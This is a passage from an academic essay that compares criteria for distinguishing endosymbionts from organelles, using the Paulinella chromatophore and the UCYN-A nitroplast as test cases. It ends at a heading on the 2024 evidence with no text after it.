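In 2022 Oborník described a continuum from endosymbionts to organelles and concluded that "organelle" is a historical label with "no solid biological relevance". The conclusion does not follow from the continuum, because a border that leaves some cases undecided can still have clear cases on either side. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, yet a four-year-old is a child and a forty-year-old is not, and the difference matters for many purposes.

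Endosymbiosis has clear cases too. The bacteria of legume roots can live in the soil, where each new plant picks them up, and no nuclear genes have taken over their essential functions. A human mitochondrion imports nearly all its proteins and cannot live anywhere else. Intermediate cases such as *Tremblaya* do not make root bacteria and mitochondria alike. Sørensen and colleagues write of a "spectrum" from endosymbiont to organelle and still place the root bacteria on one side and the *Paulinella* chromatophore on the other. Archibald had predicted with Keeling that the line would never be unambiguous, but he also co-wrote *Evolving a photosynthetic organelle* (2012), which calls the chromatophore a "bona fide" organelle.

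Oborník's argument from ancestry is better because it does not depend on the border. Biologists who classify by descent count birds as dinosaurs however much birds have changed, and on the same principle mitochondria are bacteria. But the principle does not support the exception he makes for mitosomes, which have the same bacterial ancestors as other mitochondria even though they have lost their genomes. The argument also leaves the main question open, because a mitochondrion can be a bacterium by descent and still be an organelle by function.

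Some biologists object that mitochondria and plastids can't be bacteria because so many of their proteins have other origins. Oborník answers that bacteria constantly pick up genes from elsewhere, and that the diatom *Phaeodactylum tricornutum* has more than 600 bacterial genes and is still a eukaryote. He is right that mixed ancestry is common, but organelles differ from ordinary bacteria in where the genes are. A bacterium that acquires a gene adds it to its own genome and copies it along with the rest, whereas the genes for most mitochondrial proteins are in the nucleus, and the cell copies them whether or not a particular mitochondrion survives.

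### What a graded view can predict

Neither a line between endosymbionts and organelles nor the three scales alone show the order in which a partnership changes. Predictions require a hypothesis about the steps, and Sørensen and colleagues offer one. They propose, as Nowack does, that the host first sends proteins that control its endosymbiont, and that the endosymbiont later comes to depend on imported proteins. They add that this dependence arises only where no small molecule can make up for what the endosymbiont has lost. In their final step, a general import route with its own targeting signal evolves, and hundreds of proteins come to use it.

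If this view is right, some endosymbionts should receive host proteins without having lost any essential function to the host. The root bacteria of legumes fit that description. Dependence should also set in for some functions before others. Sørensen and colleagues argue that imported small molecules cannot easily replace the copying and reading of genes, photosynthesis in a host that is short of food, or nitrogen fixation in nutrient-poor surroundings. A rule based only on protein import makes neither prediction.

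Endosymbionts do not become more integrated with their hosts at a fixed rate. *Tremblaya* and the chromatophore are of broadly similar age (roughly 100 to 200 million and 90 to 140 million years), yet the chromatophore's genome is about seven times as large. The partnership between legumes and their root bacteria is about 65 million years old, and the bacteria still live independently. Oborník suggests that some endosymbionts integrate no further because they would lose the chance to move to new hosts. Gruber is wary of calling the chromatophore an organelle "in the making", since biologists see only a snapshot of its history and cannot know how it will evolve.

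In the last step of the hypothesis, a general import route spreads quickly to hundreds of proteins. If that is right, most endosymbionts should import either very few proteins or several hundred. The evidence so far fits, because researchers have found hundreds of imported proteins in the chromatophore and the nitroplast and only single candidates in most other endosymbionts. But they have studied the others much less thoroughly, so this gap may disappear as they survey more of them. If it remains, a gradual process would contain one abrupt change, and a line drawn there would meet McCutcheon and Keeling's condition.

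## The view that shared descent marks the line

A host and its endosymbiont start out as two species with separate family trees. Gruber counts the endosymbiont as an organelle once the two trees have become one. From then on the endosymbiont leaves descendants only through its host's descendants, and any new species that forms includes both partners. He calls this "sexual symbiont integration".

### What has to be coupled

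For Gruber, an endosymbiont becomes an organelle when neither it nor its host can recombine or form new species independently of the other, and both have the same effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects a population's genes. Recombination is the mixing of DNA from different individuals, which eukaryotes do through sex and bacteria do by taking up one another's DNA. The partners recombine independently if the bacteria of two hosts can exchange DNA even though the hosts never mate. They form new species independently if one host species splits in two while both halves keep the same endosymbiont, or if two endosymbiont species evolve inside a single host species.

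| | Endosymbiont and host | Organelle and cell |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination between individuals | independent | coupled |
| Effective population sizes | different | the same |
| Individuals | two | one |
| Species names | two | one |

The single name comes from the partner that kept its own life cycle and way of recombining. Gruber uses the same test to decide which partner is the host. Oborník had suggested that, from a bacterial point of view, humans are just "very sophisticated motile incubators". Gruber replies that mitochondria are human because they have no life cycle of their own and now reproduce through the human one.

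He treats genetic, cellular and metabolic integration as causes of this coupling, but thinks none of them guarantees it. When only a few genes have been transferred, most of the endosymbiont's genome is still inherited separately. If only one partner needs the other, the independent partner can still give rise to free-living populations, even when the two divide together. Partners can also depend on each other completely and still reproduce separately. Mutual dependence is necessary, though, because a host that can live without its endosymbiont may eventually produce a lineage without it.

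### Effective population size

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced effective population size in 1931 to measure genetic drift, the random change in how common each gene variant is. Drift occurs because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others, and it is stronger in small populations. The effective size of a real population is the size of an ideal population that would drift at the same rate. In an ideal population, individuals mate at random and have equal chances of leaving offspring. For instance, a population of 1,000 may drift as much as an ideal population of 100, figures taken from *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*.

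The two numbers can be far apart. Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, describe a breed of nearly 700 horses for which Wright calculated an effective size of about two dozen, mainly because a few popular stallions fathered most of the foals. When unequal numbers of males and females are the only complication, the effective size is

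Nₑ = 4NₘN_f / (Nₘ + N_f)

where Nₘ and N_f are the numbers of breeding males and females. Six stallions and 694 mares, to take invented numbers, give 24. An ideal population of size N loses 1/(2N) of its genetic diversity to drift in each generation, which is about 0.07% for 700 horses and 2% for 24.

In an invented example, two ponds each contain 1,000 single-celled hosts, and every host has one strain of endosymbiotic bacterium. The hosts reproduce without sex, by dividing in two. Each winter 100 hosts in each pond survive by chance, and their descendants refill the pond in spring.

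In one pond, the bacteria pass only from a host to its daughter cells. If only 100 hosts survive the year, next year's hosts descend from them, and next year's bacteria descend from the bacteria inside them. A strain dies out when the last host carrying it dies, so chance affects both partners alike and their effective population sizes match. Strains from different hosts never meet, so they cannot exchange DNA. If a drought splits the pond permanently, the hosts on each side diverge and their bacteria diverge with them. The partnership is therefore coupled, and if neither partner can live alone, the bacterium is an organelle by Gruber's criterion.

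In the other pond, a bacterium can leave a dying host and enter another. The 100 survivors may end up with bacteria from 400 of the original hosts, or from only five if those strains spread quickly. The hosts' effective population size is the same as before, but the bacteria's may be much larger or smaller. Strains that meet inside one cell can exchange DNA, although their hosts never do. If birds carry bacteria between the two halves of the divided pond, the hosts may become two species that share one bacterium. The bacterium therefore remains an endosymbiont, however much it and its host depend on each other.

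### Coral algae and mitochondria

Gruber uses reef corals and their algae, dinoflagellates mostly of the genus *Symbiodinium*, as an example of a partnership that is not coupled. Many corals pick up their algae from the sea in each generation, one coral can house several species or strains at once, and one strain can live in several species of coral. The number of algae that breed therefore has no fixed relation to the number of corals that do. Either partner could form a new species by itself, for example by changing the range of partners it accepts.

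Mitochondria are his example of full coupling. They pass to daughter cells whenever a cell divides, and most of the genes they depend on are in the nucleus, where those genes recombine with the host's other genes. The bacteria in a person's gut can move to another person or outlive their host, but a human mitochondrion can reach the next generation only through human reproduction.

Mitochondria are awkward for this view because they usually come from one parent, in humans the mother. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* (2015) describes this pattern as "nearly ubiquitous". A man can pass nuclear genes to his children but normally not mitochondria, so a population's nuclear and mitochondrial genes do not descend from exactly the same people. Gruber concedes that mitochondria are an exception to the usual rules of inheritance, but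 argues that they are still coupled to the eukaryote because they go through its cell divisions and fertilisation in the same order as everything else in the cell.

This answer works for the formation of species but less well for effective population size. A mother and father together have four copies of each nuclear gene, but only the mother passes on her mitochondria, so biologists often expect the effective size for mitochondria to be a quarter of that for nuclear genes. The gap can be much wider. *Genetic Diversity, Heteroplasmy, and Recombination in Mitochondrial Genomes of Daphnia pulex* (2022) reports average estimates of 32,300 for mitochondria and 640,000 for the nuclear genome across ten populations of a water flea in the American Midwest. After allowing for the two copies of each nuclear gene, the researchers calculated a ratio of 0.025, against the 0.5 they expected.

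They attribute the gap to natural selection. Mitochondrial DNA hardly recombines, so when selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the harmless variants on the same molecule. They do not think that population crashes explain the gap, because these water fleas survive dry periods as resting eggs that contain both genomes.

Taken literally, the requirement of equal effective sizes would exclude mitochondria, the clearest examples of organelles. But the gap in these water fleas could have arisen without their mitochondria leaving the hosts' line of descent. A better requirement would be that an endosymbiont is passed on only through its host's reproduction. A difference in effective size would then be a reason to look for transfer between hosts. Gruber's arguments about mitochondria support this version.

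Inheritance from one parent also has exceptions among the water fleas. In one population of a related species, the researchers found two very different mitochondrial genomes in every animal, which they attribute to fathers occasionally passing on mitochondria. Mitochondria can also cross between species that interbreed. Gruber replies that they cross by mating, just as nuclear genes do. He considers the movement of plastid genomes through plant grafts a more drastic challenge, because it involves no mating.

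Oborník also objects to the word "sexual". Mitochondrial and plastid genes do not undergo sexual recombination, and the nuclear genes that do are outside the organelle, where many of them have always been. He is right that the name is misleading, but the objection barely weakens the criterion, which depends on whether the partners reproduce together.

### What the criterion leaves out

This approach is attractive because it does not depend on how the partners became integrated. The endosymbiont may have hundreds of genes or none, any number of membranes, and any route for importing proteins. Genes that either partner picked up from unrelated bacteria make no difference. Unlike Nowack's criterion, the approach does not require deciding whether the host benefits. An organelle also keeps its classification when it loses its last gene, which it would not under Oborník's proposal.

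Gruber can also apply his criterion to domesticated animals and plants, because it doesn't depend on any particular molecule. Breeders decide which individuals reproduce and how many, so a domesticated species has lost much of the kind of independence he cares about. These species still don't meet the criterion, because many have gone wild, people can manage without any particular one, and new species can form without any change in the breeders. For example, hexaploid wheat, which has six sets of chromosomes, arose under cultivation while humans remained a single species.

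Oborník answers that control over breeding is a tool of domestication and the first condition for its success, so it cannot measure how far integration has gone. Shared descent may likewise come early inside cells and, by cutting bacteria off from replacement genes, cause the dependence on host proteins that Nowack looks for. A bacterium could then count as an organelle by Gruber's criterion, though not yet by Nowack's, before its host had sent it any protein.

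On this view, the diatom inside a dinotom could qualify as an organelle if it never changes hosts and never mates with the diatoms of other hosts, even though it is almost a complete alga and probably imports no host proteins. Gruber mentions such dinoflagellates among the unclear cases but does not classify them.

### The insect endosymbionts

Oborník mainly objects that many bacteria that are obligate endosymbionts (unable to live without their host) would become organelles, because they form new species together with their hosts. Gruber largely accepts this, conceding that some obligate endosymbionts of insects meet his criterion in full. He relies on a 2008 review by Moran, McCutcheon and Nakabachi, which divides the inherited bacteria of insects into two groups. Facultative endosymbionts, which the insect can live without, sometimes move between hosts, and their genomes have traces of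 recombination. Obligate ones do not move between hosts, have no such traces, and diversify along with their insects.

He hesitates to call them organelles because some insects have replaced one obligate endosymbiont with another. He would therefore also consider the risk that a given endosymbiont will be replaced. This is not a good reason to exclude them, because what happens to a lineage later does not determine what its endosymbiont is now. As he notes, some dinoflagellates have replaced their plastids, and biologists still count the old plastids as organelles. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* lost their mitochondria entirely, and those were organelles too.

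Under the shared-descent criterion, then, some insect bacteria count as organelles. Oborník expects biologists to find this "equally unacceptable" as his own plan to call mitochondria bacteria. They may, but McCutcheon and Keeling's condition rules out tradition as a basis for the line. According to *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* (2022), the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had already put organelles and inherited symbionts into one framework in 1952. The import criterion has a similar but smaller effect, since it would also make organelles of some insect bacteria, as Oborník points out.

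A better reason to resist the result is that it would make the word "organelle" less informative. A mitochondrion that imports more than a thousand proteins and a bacterium that makes all its own would both be organelles, and biologists would need another term for the difference. Gruber's criterion works well for deciding whether host and endosymbiont are one species or two, but it does not measure how much of the endosymbiont's work the host has taken over.

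The shared-descent criterion is harder to test than the import criterion because, as Gruber admits, researchers cannot easily show that endosymbionts never recombine independently. Matching family trees and the absence of recombination in the genome are good evidence, but a rare transfer between hosts could go undetected. If researchers found one, they would have to decide how many transfers are too many. Gruber still counts plastids as organelles even though grafting can move them between plants, so he must tolerate some exceptions, which makes his yes-or-no test partly a matter of degree.

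### Hosts without sex

Some hosts never mate, sometimes because of an endosymbiont. Oborník mentions *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes some parasitic wasps reproduce without males. Gruber allows for such hosts by requiring that recombination be coupled "if it occurs". For hosts without sex, like those in the invented ponds, his criterion requires that the bacteria not recombine on their own and that their family tree match that of the hosts.

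In asexual hosts, the difficulty about mitochondria disappears because nuclear and mitochondrial genes come from one parent. But the criterion also becomes easier to meet, since any bacterium that passes strictly from parent to offspring has the same line of descent as the host's nucleus, whether or not it does anything for the host. Only the requirement that each partner need the other keeps a harmless bacterium that the host can live without from counting as an organelle. Biologists often define species by interbreeding, so for hosts that never interbreed, forming species together means little more than that two lineages have diverged together.

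Gruber applies the criterion to one such case, *Paulinella*, in which each partner needs the other and nobody has found evidence of sexual recombination in either. He concludes that the 1895 description of the amoeba is enough for both partners and that the chromatophore needs no species name of its own. He admits that his conclusion relies on an absence of evidence. It would still hold if the amoebae were found to mate sometimes, provided that chromatophores passed between them only through mating. Regular transfer by any other route would overturn it.

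## The Paulinella chromatophore as a test case

In 2006, Theissen and Martin disagreed with Bhattacharya and Archibald about whether the chromatophore of *Paulinella* was an organelle. At the time, nobody knew whether any host-made protein entered it. Researchers have since learned more about it than about most other borderline cases, so we can see how it would be classified under each definition as the evidence came in.

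### The amoeba and its two chromatophores

*Paulinella* is a genus of small amoebae with silica shells. Some species eat bacteria, including cyanobacteria, according to *Cymbomonas tetramitiformis*, a paper about a green alga that also eats bacteria. Others live entirely by photosynthesis. Biologists have described three of these: *P. chromatophora* and *P. micropora* from fresh water, and *P. longichromatophora* from the sea.

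Each photosynthetic *Paulinella* cell has two chromatophores, which fill much of the cell. A chromatophore has about 140 times the volume of its free-living relatives, but Sørensen and colleagues note that it still looks more like a cyanobacterium than a chloroplast. It has two membranes, and the space between them contains a thick layer of peptidoglycan, the mesh that forms the wall of most bacteria.

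The partnership is estimated to be 90 to 140 million years old, though some older papers put it at 60 million. Even at 140 million years, it would be less than a tenth as old as the chloroplast. The chromatophore descends from the alpha-cyanobacteria, whereas chloroplasts descend from the beta-cyanobacteria.

When the amoeba divides, one of its two chromatophores goes to the new cell and the other stays behind. Each chromatophore then divides once, tightly synchronised with the cell cycle, so the number per cell stays fixed.

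The amoeba takes five to seven days to double, even in rich medium, and grows only in dim light, according to *Evidence of a putative CO2 delivery system to the chromatophore* (2024). Free-living *Synechococcus*, a relative of the chromatophore's ancestor, can double more than 1.4 times a day and tolerates light up to a hundred times as bright. Missing photosynthesis genes are unlikely to explain the difference, because the chromatophore and the nucleus together have all the necessary genes.

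### What the genomes could not settle

The chromatophore genome has about one million base pairs and 860 to 878 protein-coding genes, depending on the species and strain. Sørensen and colleagues estimate that it has lost about two thirds of its original coding capacity. Over the same period, the nucleus gained about 60 genes from the chromatophore by endosymbiotic gene transfer and about 170 from other bacteria by horizontal gene transfer.

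The first of these counts has risen as researchers have sequenced more of the amoeba's genes. Biologists knew of at least two transferred genes when Nowack, Vogel and colleagues (2011) looked for them in *Endosymbiotic Gene Transfer and Transcriptional Regulation of Transferred Genes in Paulinella chromatophora*, and had found more than 30 by 2012. Oberleitner, Poschmann and colleagues (2020) give around 70 in *The Puzzle of Metabolite Exchange and Identification of Putative Octotrico Peptide Repeat*. The genes from other bacteria became prominent when Nowack, Price and colleagues (2016) argued in *Gene transfers from diverse bacteria compensate for reductive genome evolution* that these genes make up for some of what the chromatophore has lost.

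The transferred genes have evidently been in the nucleus for some time and are not contamination from chromatophore DNA. At least some contain introns, stretches that a eukaryotic cell cuts out of the RNA copy, and their chemical composition is closer to that of nuclear genes than to that of chromatophore genes.

But none of this showed that a protein enters the chromatophore. The host might be making up for the lost genes with small molecules alone. A transferred gene is better evidence, but its protein could work elsewhere in the cell. This seems to have happened in *Angomonas deanei*, where one nuclear gene apparently came from the bacterium and its enzyme works in a different compartment of the host. Bionity's *Amoeba may offer key clue to photosynthetic evolution*, a news report on the 2012 experiments, describes other bacterial endosymbionts that have transferred some genes to the host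 but do not appear to have any machinery for taking the proteins back.

Genes from other bacteria are weaker evidence still, because an amoeba whose ancestors ate bacteria could have picked them up for its own use. The best clue was that most of the transferred genes known by 2012 were involved in photosynthesis, which the amoeba carries out only in the chromatophore. Researchers still had to find the proteins inside the chromatophore and show that the host had made them.

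### The experiments of 2012

Nowack and Grossman (2012), in *Trafficking of protein into the recently established photosynthetic organelles of Paulinella chromatophora*, showed that the proteins PsaE and PsaK are imported into the chromatophore. Both are small parts of photosystem I, one of the large protein assemblies that capture light in photosynthesis. Their genes are in the nucleus, while the chromatophore encodes other parts of the assembly.

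1. They isolated photosystem I and identified its parts, using antibodies and reading the first amino acids of the chains. PsaE and two different PsaK proteins were among them.
2. They tested where the cell makes these proteins. The chromatophore has ribosomes of the bacterial type and the cytoplasm has eukaryotic ones, and some drugs stop one type without stopping the other. Nowack and Grossman gave the amoebae a radioactive label that marks newly made proteins and blocked each type of ribosome separately. The results indicated that eukaryotic ribosomes make PsaE and PsaK.
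3. They located PsaE in the cell with an antibody attached to gold particles, which are visible in an electron microscope. Gold collected on the chromatophore's photosynthetic membranes. It also appeared on the Golgi apparatus, a stack of membrane compartments in which the host sorts proteins and packs them into vesicles.

The second step, the inhibitor experiment, is the most important for the dispute. If Nowack and Grossman had only found PsaE in the chromatophore, it could have come from an overlooked chromatophore gene, or from nuclear messenger RNA that had entered and been translated there. Both explanations require bacterial-type ribosomes to build the protein, so the experiment counts against both.

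*Evolving a photosynthetic organelle*, a commentary from the same year, discusses these results under a heading that calls protein import "the last piece of the puzzle". For anyone who accepted Theissen and Martin's test, the dispute over *Paulinella* was settled in 2012, but it was still unclear how much the chromatophore imported. PsaE and PsaK are each about 70 amino acids long (7.5 and 7.8 kilodaltons). Most proteins are several times as long, so a route that admits these two might not admit an ordinary enzyme.

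### Hundreds of imported proteins

Singer, Poschmann and colleagues (2017), in *Massive protein import into the early-evolutionary-stage photosynthetic organelle*, surveyed the proteins of the whole chromatophore by isolating chromatophores from broken amoebae and analysing their contents with mass spectrometry. In this method, an enzyme cuts the proteins into fragments, an instrument measures the fragments' masses, and a computer matches them to the proteins that the organism's known genes would produce. Oberleitner and colleagues used the method on the same amoeba and compared the fragments with 60,108 sequences derived from the amoeba's RNA and 867 from the chromatophore genome.

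Singer and colleagues found around 200 nucleus-encoded proteins in the chromatophore. Many of the longer ones began with a similar extra sequence that looked like a targeting signal. When they searched the rest of the amoeba's sequences for it, the list of likely imports grew to 432.

More than half of the proteins on that list are therefore predicted from sequence. The directly detected part also has a small error rate, since the method accepts about 1% false identifications, and Oberleitner and colleagues later dismissed one candidate that rested on a single fragment. But a few doubtful proteins make little difference to the total. Together with the chromatophore's own 867 genes, that total implies that nuclear genes encode a third of the chromatophore's proteins. *Taming the perils of photosynthesis by eukaryotes* gives the same fraction.

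The second species gives a similar result. *Amoeba Genome Reveals Dominant Host Contribution to Plastid Endosymbiosis* reports 291 proteins with the signal in a strain of *P. micropora*.

Most of the proteins the chromatophore imports are the host's own. In *Photosynthesis originates from undigested bacteria*, a press release from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, Nowack said that hardly any of them descend from the cyanobacterium and that some come from other bacteria the amoeba had preyed on. The 60 or so transferred genes thus account for only a small part of the imported proteins.

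Around a fifth of the long imported proteins probably help to copy, repair or read genes. Two of them, a DNA polymerase and a DNA ligase, supply parts missing from the chromatophore's own machinery for copying and repairing DNA. Imported proteins may also control how active the chromatophore's genes are. Oberleitner and colleagues identified a family of them that resembles the nucleus-encoded regulators of chloroplast genes in green algae, although the two families seem to have evolved separately. This control would be useful because complexes like photosystem I need matching amounts of proteins from the chromatophore and nuclear genomes, but a cell has about 100 copies of the first and only one or two of the second.

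The proteins imported into the chromatophore fall into two size classes. Short ones have fewer than 90 amino acids and no obvious targeting signal, while long ones have more than 250 and usually begin with the signal. Both classes include metabolic enzymes and DNA-binding proteins, so a protein's size rather than its function seems to determine whether it needs the signal.

Some of the short proteins resemble peptides that legumes and aphids make for their bacteria, and in the laboratory they kill *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. This does not show that the amoeba uses them to subdue the chromatophore, because short proteins whose sequences suggest other functions, such as binding DNA, also kill *E. coli*, and the effect appears at concentrations that the cell probably never reaches. Sørensen and colleagues report another proposal, that the proteins harm bacteria by binding to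 their membranes, and that this ability helps the proteins enter the chromatophore.

### The two-part signal and the route in

The signal on the long proteins, called the chromatophore transit peptide, is about 200 amino acids long and has two parts. The cell cuts off the first part, about 50 amino acids long, during import. The second part, unlike a typical mitochondrial signal, stays attached to most of the proteins after they arrive.

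Nowack's group has proposed the following route, which Klimenko, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *The Paulinella chromatophore transit peptide part2 adopts a structural fold*, set out:

1. While a ribosome is still building the protein, a water-repelling helix in the first part anchors it in the membrane of the endoplasmic reticulum, where the host's secretory pathway begins. Most of the protein ends up inside that compartment.
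2. The protein moves through the Golgi apparatus. Another stretch of the first part binds the adaptor proteins that load cargo into vesicles.
3. The vesicle fuses with the chromatophore's outer membrane and releases the protein into the space between the two membranes. The cell probably cuts off the first part at about this stage.
4. With the second part still attached, the protein crosses the peptidoglycan and the inner membrane.

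The evidence is strongest for the early steps. The first part has the features that sort proteins into vesicles, and gold labelling placed PsaE in the Golgi. Fusion with the outer membrane is plausible because that membrane seems to belong to the host. It looks like a host membrane in electron micrographs, and the chromatophore has lost its genes for typical parts of a bacterial outer membrane, with no sign that they moved to the nucleus. Short proteins probably take the same route, though what directs them into the pathway is unclear. *How protein targeting to primary plastids via the endomembrane system* describes earlier computer analyses that predicted secretory pathway signals on the amoeba's chromatophore proteins, but Sørensen and colleagues report that PsaE and PsaK lack the usual ones.

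Nobody knows how the fourth step works. Klimenko and colleagues looked for clues to what the second part of the signal does by determining its shape. They made this part of three chromatophore proteins in *E. coli* and obtained crystal structures for two of them. AlphaFold3, a program that predicts protein shapes, had failed to model these two reliably. Each has a compact core with a flexible arm, and the two cores are almost identical. The cores resemble a family of enzymes that split certain small molecules, but they lack the amino acid thought to carry out that reaction, so the second part is probably not an enzyme.

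Klimenko and colleagues conclude that the long proteins enter the chromatophore already folded, whereas mitochondria and chloroplasts mostly take in unfolded chains. They infer this from the shape of the signal, since nobody has observed a protein crossing. If they are right, the peptidoglycan layer could be a serious obstacle. In *E. coli* it lets through folded proteins of up to about 50 kilodaltons, but some of the long proteins exceed 100, and the layer is usually thicker and more tightly linked in cyanobacteria. Nobody has yet analysed the chromatophore's peptidoglycan. Klimenko and colleagues also tested whether the second part of the signal binds to pieces of *E. coli* peptidoglycan and detected no binding. Nobody has identified a channel or gate in the inner membrane.

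### How the verdict changed

The table shows how each definition classifies the chromatophore at three dates. Nowack published her criterion in 2014, Gruber published his in 2019, and Oborník's proposal also came after the dispute, so the entries for dates before publication apply these definitions retrospectively.

| Definition | 2006 | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any import of nucleus-encoded proteins (Theissen and Martin) | endosymbiont, since no import was known | organelle | organelle |
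| A transferred gene whose protein returns (the 1985 criterion as Gruber reports it) | not shown | organelle | organelle |
| Dependence on imported proteins (Nowack) | not shown | likely | organelle |
| Three scales of integration (Keeling and Archibald) | high on cellular integration, genetic integration unclear | some genetic integration shown | high on all three |
| Shared descent (Gruber) | organelle, if neither partner recombines or spreads alone | the same | the same |
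| Loss of the whole genome (Oborník) | bacterium | bacterium | bacterium |

The chromatophore did not change between 2006 and 2017, so every change in the table comes from new evidence. The experiments on PsaE and PsaK were enough to classify it as an organelle under the first two definitions. They did not meet Nowack's criterion, because nobody had shown by 2012 that the chromatophore could not multiply without those two proteins. The later finding that it imports a DNA polymerase and a ligase that it cannot make is much better evidence of dependence, but it is indirect, because researchers still had no method for altering the amoeba's genes in 2020.

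The classification by shared descent stayed the same throughout because it doesn't depend on what is inside the chromatophore, though it still rests on an absence of evidence. The classification under Oborník's border is also stable, but it counts both the chromatophore, which makes two thirds of its own proteins, and the human mitochondrion, which makes about 1%, as bacteria.

Since 2012, most of the literature has called the chromatophore an organelle. *Cymbomonas tetramitiformis* used the term in 2016, before the survey of the chromatophore's proteins, though it also described the chromatophore as an early step. *Amoeba Genome Reveals Dominant Host Contribution to Plastid Endosymbiosis* calls it an organelle because it has two import pathways, one for each size class of protein.

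Gross and Bhattacharya were right in 2011 that transferred genes pointed to import, but later evidence has gone against their argument from the shortage of carrier genes. Oberleitner and colleagues count only 19 carriers that the chromatophore probably makes for its inner membrane, compared with about 89 for the outer surface of a free-living relative. They expected nucleus-encoded carriers to fill the gap, as in chloroplasts, but found none in the inner membrane when they searched concentrated samples of the chromatophore's membrane proteins.

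Sugars, amino acids and other substances must still cross that membrane. Oberleitner and colleagues suggest that some of the short imported proteins, which contain either a single membrane-spanning helix or helices with one water-repelling face, make it more permeable. Nobody has tested this. Until someone does, the lack of carrier genes is poor evidence that a host inserts its own carriers, and biologists should be careful about using it to infer import in other endosymbionts.

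### What came first

If import had evolved mainly to return the proteins of transferred genes, we would expect those genes to supply most of the proteins the chromatophore imports, but they supply only a small part. The mix of imported proteins fits better with the order that Nowack (2014) proposed in *Paulinella chromatophora* before the survey, in which the host's own proteins come early.

But the proteins the chromatophore imports now are only a rough guide to those it imported first. Import could have begun with a few transferred proteins such as PsaE, and the host could have added hundreds of its own once a general route existed. *P. chromatophora* and *P. micropora* share a two-part signal with the same important structural features, so the route for long proteins probably evolved before the two species separated. Comparing them can therefore show what changed afterwards, but it reveals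 little about which proteins were imported first.

The order of events is more certain for essential functions such as DNA repair. Protein import probably came before the chromatophore lost its own genes for these functions, or at about the same time, which is consistent with both histories.

The chromatophore also bears on the two accounts of how protein import began in mitochondria and chloroplasts. It imports hundreds of proteins but apparently has no host-made carriers in its inner membrane. Import can therefore be useful without the carriers that Cavalier-Smith thought it needed, for instance by replacing enzymes. The chromatophore also has no known porins, and its outer membrane probably came from the host, so its import is unlikely to have begun with control of porins, the origin that Gross and Bhattacharya proposed for import in mitochondria and chloroplasts.

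### Why one lineage is a weak guide

The chromatophore may not show what chloroplasts and mitochondria looked like when they were young. Bhattacharya and his colleagues have proposed using *Paulinella* as a model for early protein import into chloroplasts, but *How protein targeting to primary plastids via the endomembrane system* argues that the chromatophore and chloroplasts arose independently from different cyanobacteria and may have become organelles by very different routes. As evidence, it notes that no photosynthetic protein in plants and their algal relatives carries the signal peptide typical of the secretory pathway.

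Later findings support the objection. The chromatophore's outer membrane seems to come from the host, whereas the outer membranes of mitochondria and chloroplasts retain bacterial types of channel protein. The long proteins it imports probably arrive in vesicles, already folded. These differences could reflect age if chloroplasts once used a similar route and later replaced it, but no evidence from living organisms shows that they did.

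Mitochondria are a more distant comparison. The amoeba was already a complete eukaryote when it took in the cyanobacterium, with a Golgi apparatus, a secretory pathway and mitochondria that imported proteins. Biologists disagree about how much of this machinery the host of the first mitochondria had. If it had no secretory pathway, it could not have sent proteins to its endosymbiont in vesicles, as the amoeba does.

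The three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species inherited their chromatophores from a single acquisition, so they count as one case. One case can disprove a general rule, such as the rule that a body must import proteins through machinery like that of mitochondria to become an organelle. It cannot show which order of events is usual, and partnerships that started in the same way but died out would have left no trace.

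## The nitroplast and whether gene transfer is needed

The nitroplast is a better test than the chromatophore of whether an organelle must have transferred genes to its host's nucleus. The chromatophore cannot settle this because it has both transferred some 60 genes and imported hundreds of proteins. The nitroplast also imports hundreds of proteins, but researchers have found no gene that moved from it to the nucleus. It is therefore an organelle by Theissen and Martin's test and an endosymbiont by the 1985 criterion as Gruber reports it.

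### UCYN-A and its alga

All organisms need nitrogen to make proteins and DNA. Most of the air is nitrogen gas, but only certain bacteria and archaea (another group of cells without a nucleus) can fix it, that is, turn it into a form that living things can use, such as ammonia. In much of the open ocean, a shortage of usable nitrogen limits the growth of algae.

In 1998 Jonathan Zehr, a marine scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found a short piece of DNA in Pacific seawater that seemed to come from an unknown nitrogen-fixing cyanobacterium, which he and his colleagues named UCYN-A. *Discovery of an Endosymbiotic Nitrogen-Fixing Cyanobacterium UCYN-A in Braarudosphaera bigelowii (Prymnesiophyceae)* (Hagino, Onuma and colleagues, 2013) reported it inside a single-celled marine alga whose fossils go back about 100 million years. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Scientists discover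 first nitrogen-fixing organelle*, Kyoko Hagino needed more than 300 sampling trips and over a decade to grow the alga in the laboratory. Sørensen and colleagues estimate that UCYN-A and its hosts have evolved together for about 91 million years, so the partnership is roughly as old as the one in *Paulinella*.

Each algal cell normally has one UCYN-A, which sits between the two chloroplasts. It has kept the two membranes and the peptidoglycan wall of a cyanobacterium, and the host makes a third membrane that surrounds them. The alga supplies UCYN-A with carbon compounds from photosynthesis. UCYN-A fixes nitrogen during the day and quickly passes it to the alga, so the alga is largely independent of nitrogen in the surrounding water, according to idw's *From a tiny cell to the global ocean* (2026), a press release on a study that modelled this exchange.

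UCYN-A's genome has about 1.4 million base pairs. Suzuki, Kawachi and colleagues (2021), in *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont*, sequenced the UCYN-A from a single algal cell and found slightly more, 1,496,411 base pairs with 1,188 protein-coding genes. The genes for nitrogen fixation are all there, but three major pathways are missing:

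- photosystem II, the assembly that splits water during photosynthesis and releases oxygen
- the Calvin cycle, which builds sugars from carbon dioxide
- the tricarboxylic acid cycle, which extracts energy and building materials from food molecules

Losing photosystem II, which produces oxygen, may have been an advantage, because oxygen inactivates nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. UCYN-A still has photosystem I, which could supply nitrogenase with electrons. But it can't make its own sugars, and by 2021 nobody had managed to grow it alone. Metabolic integration could explain all of this, since sugars are small molecules that the host can provide.

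### The evidence of 2024

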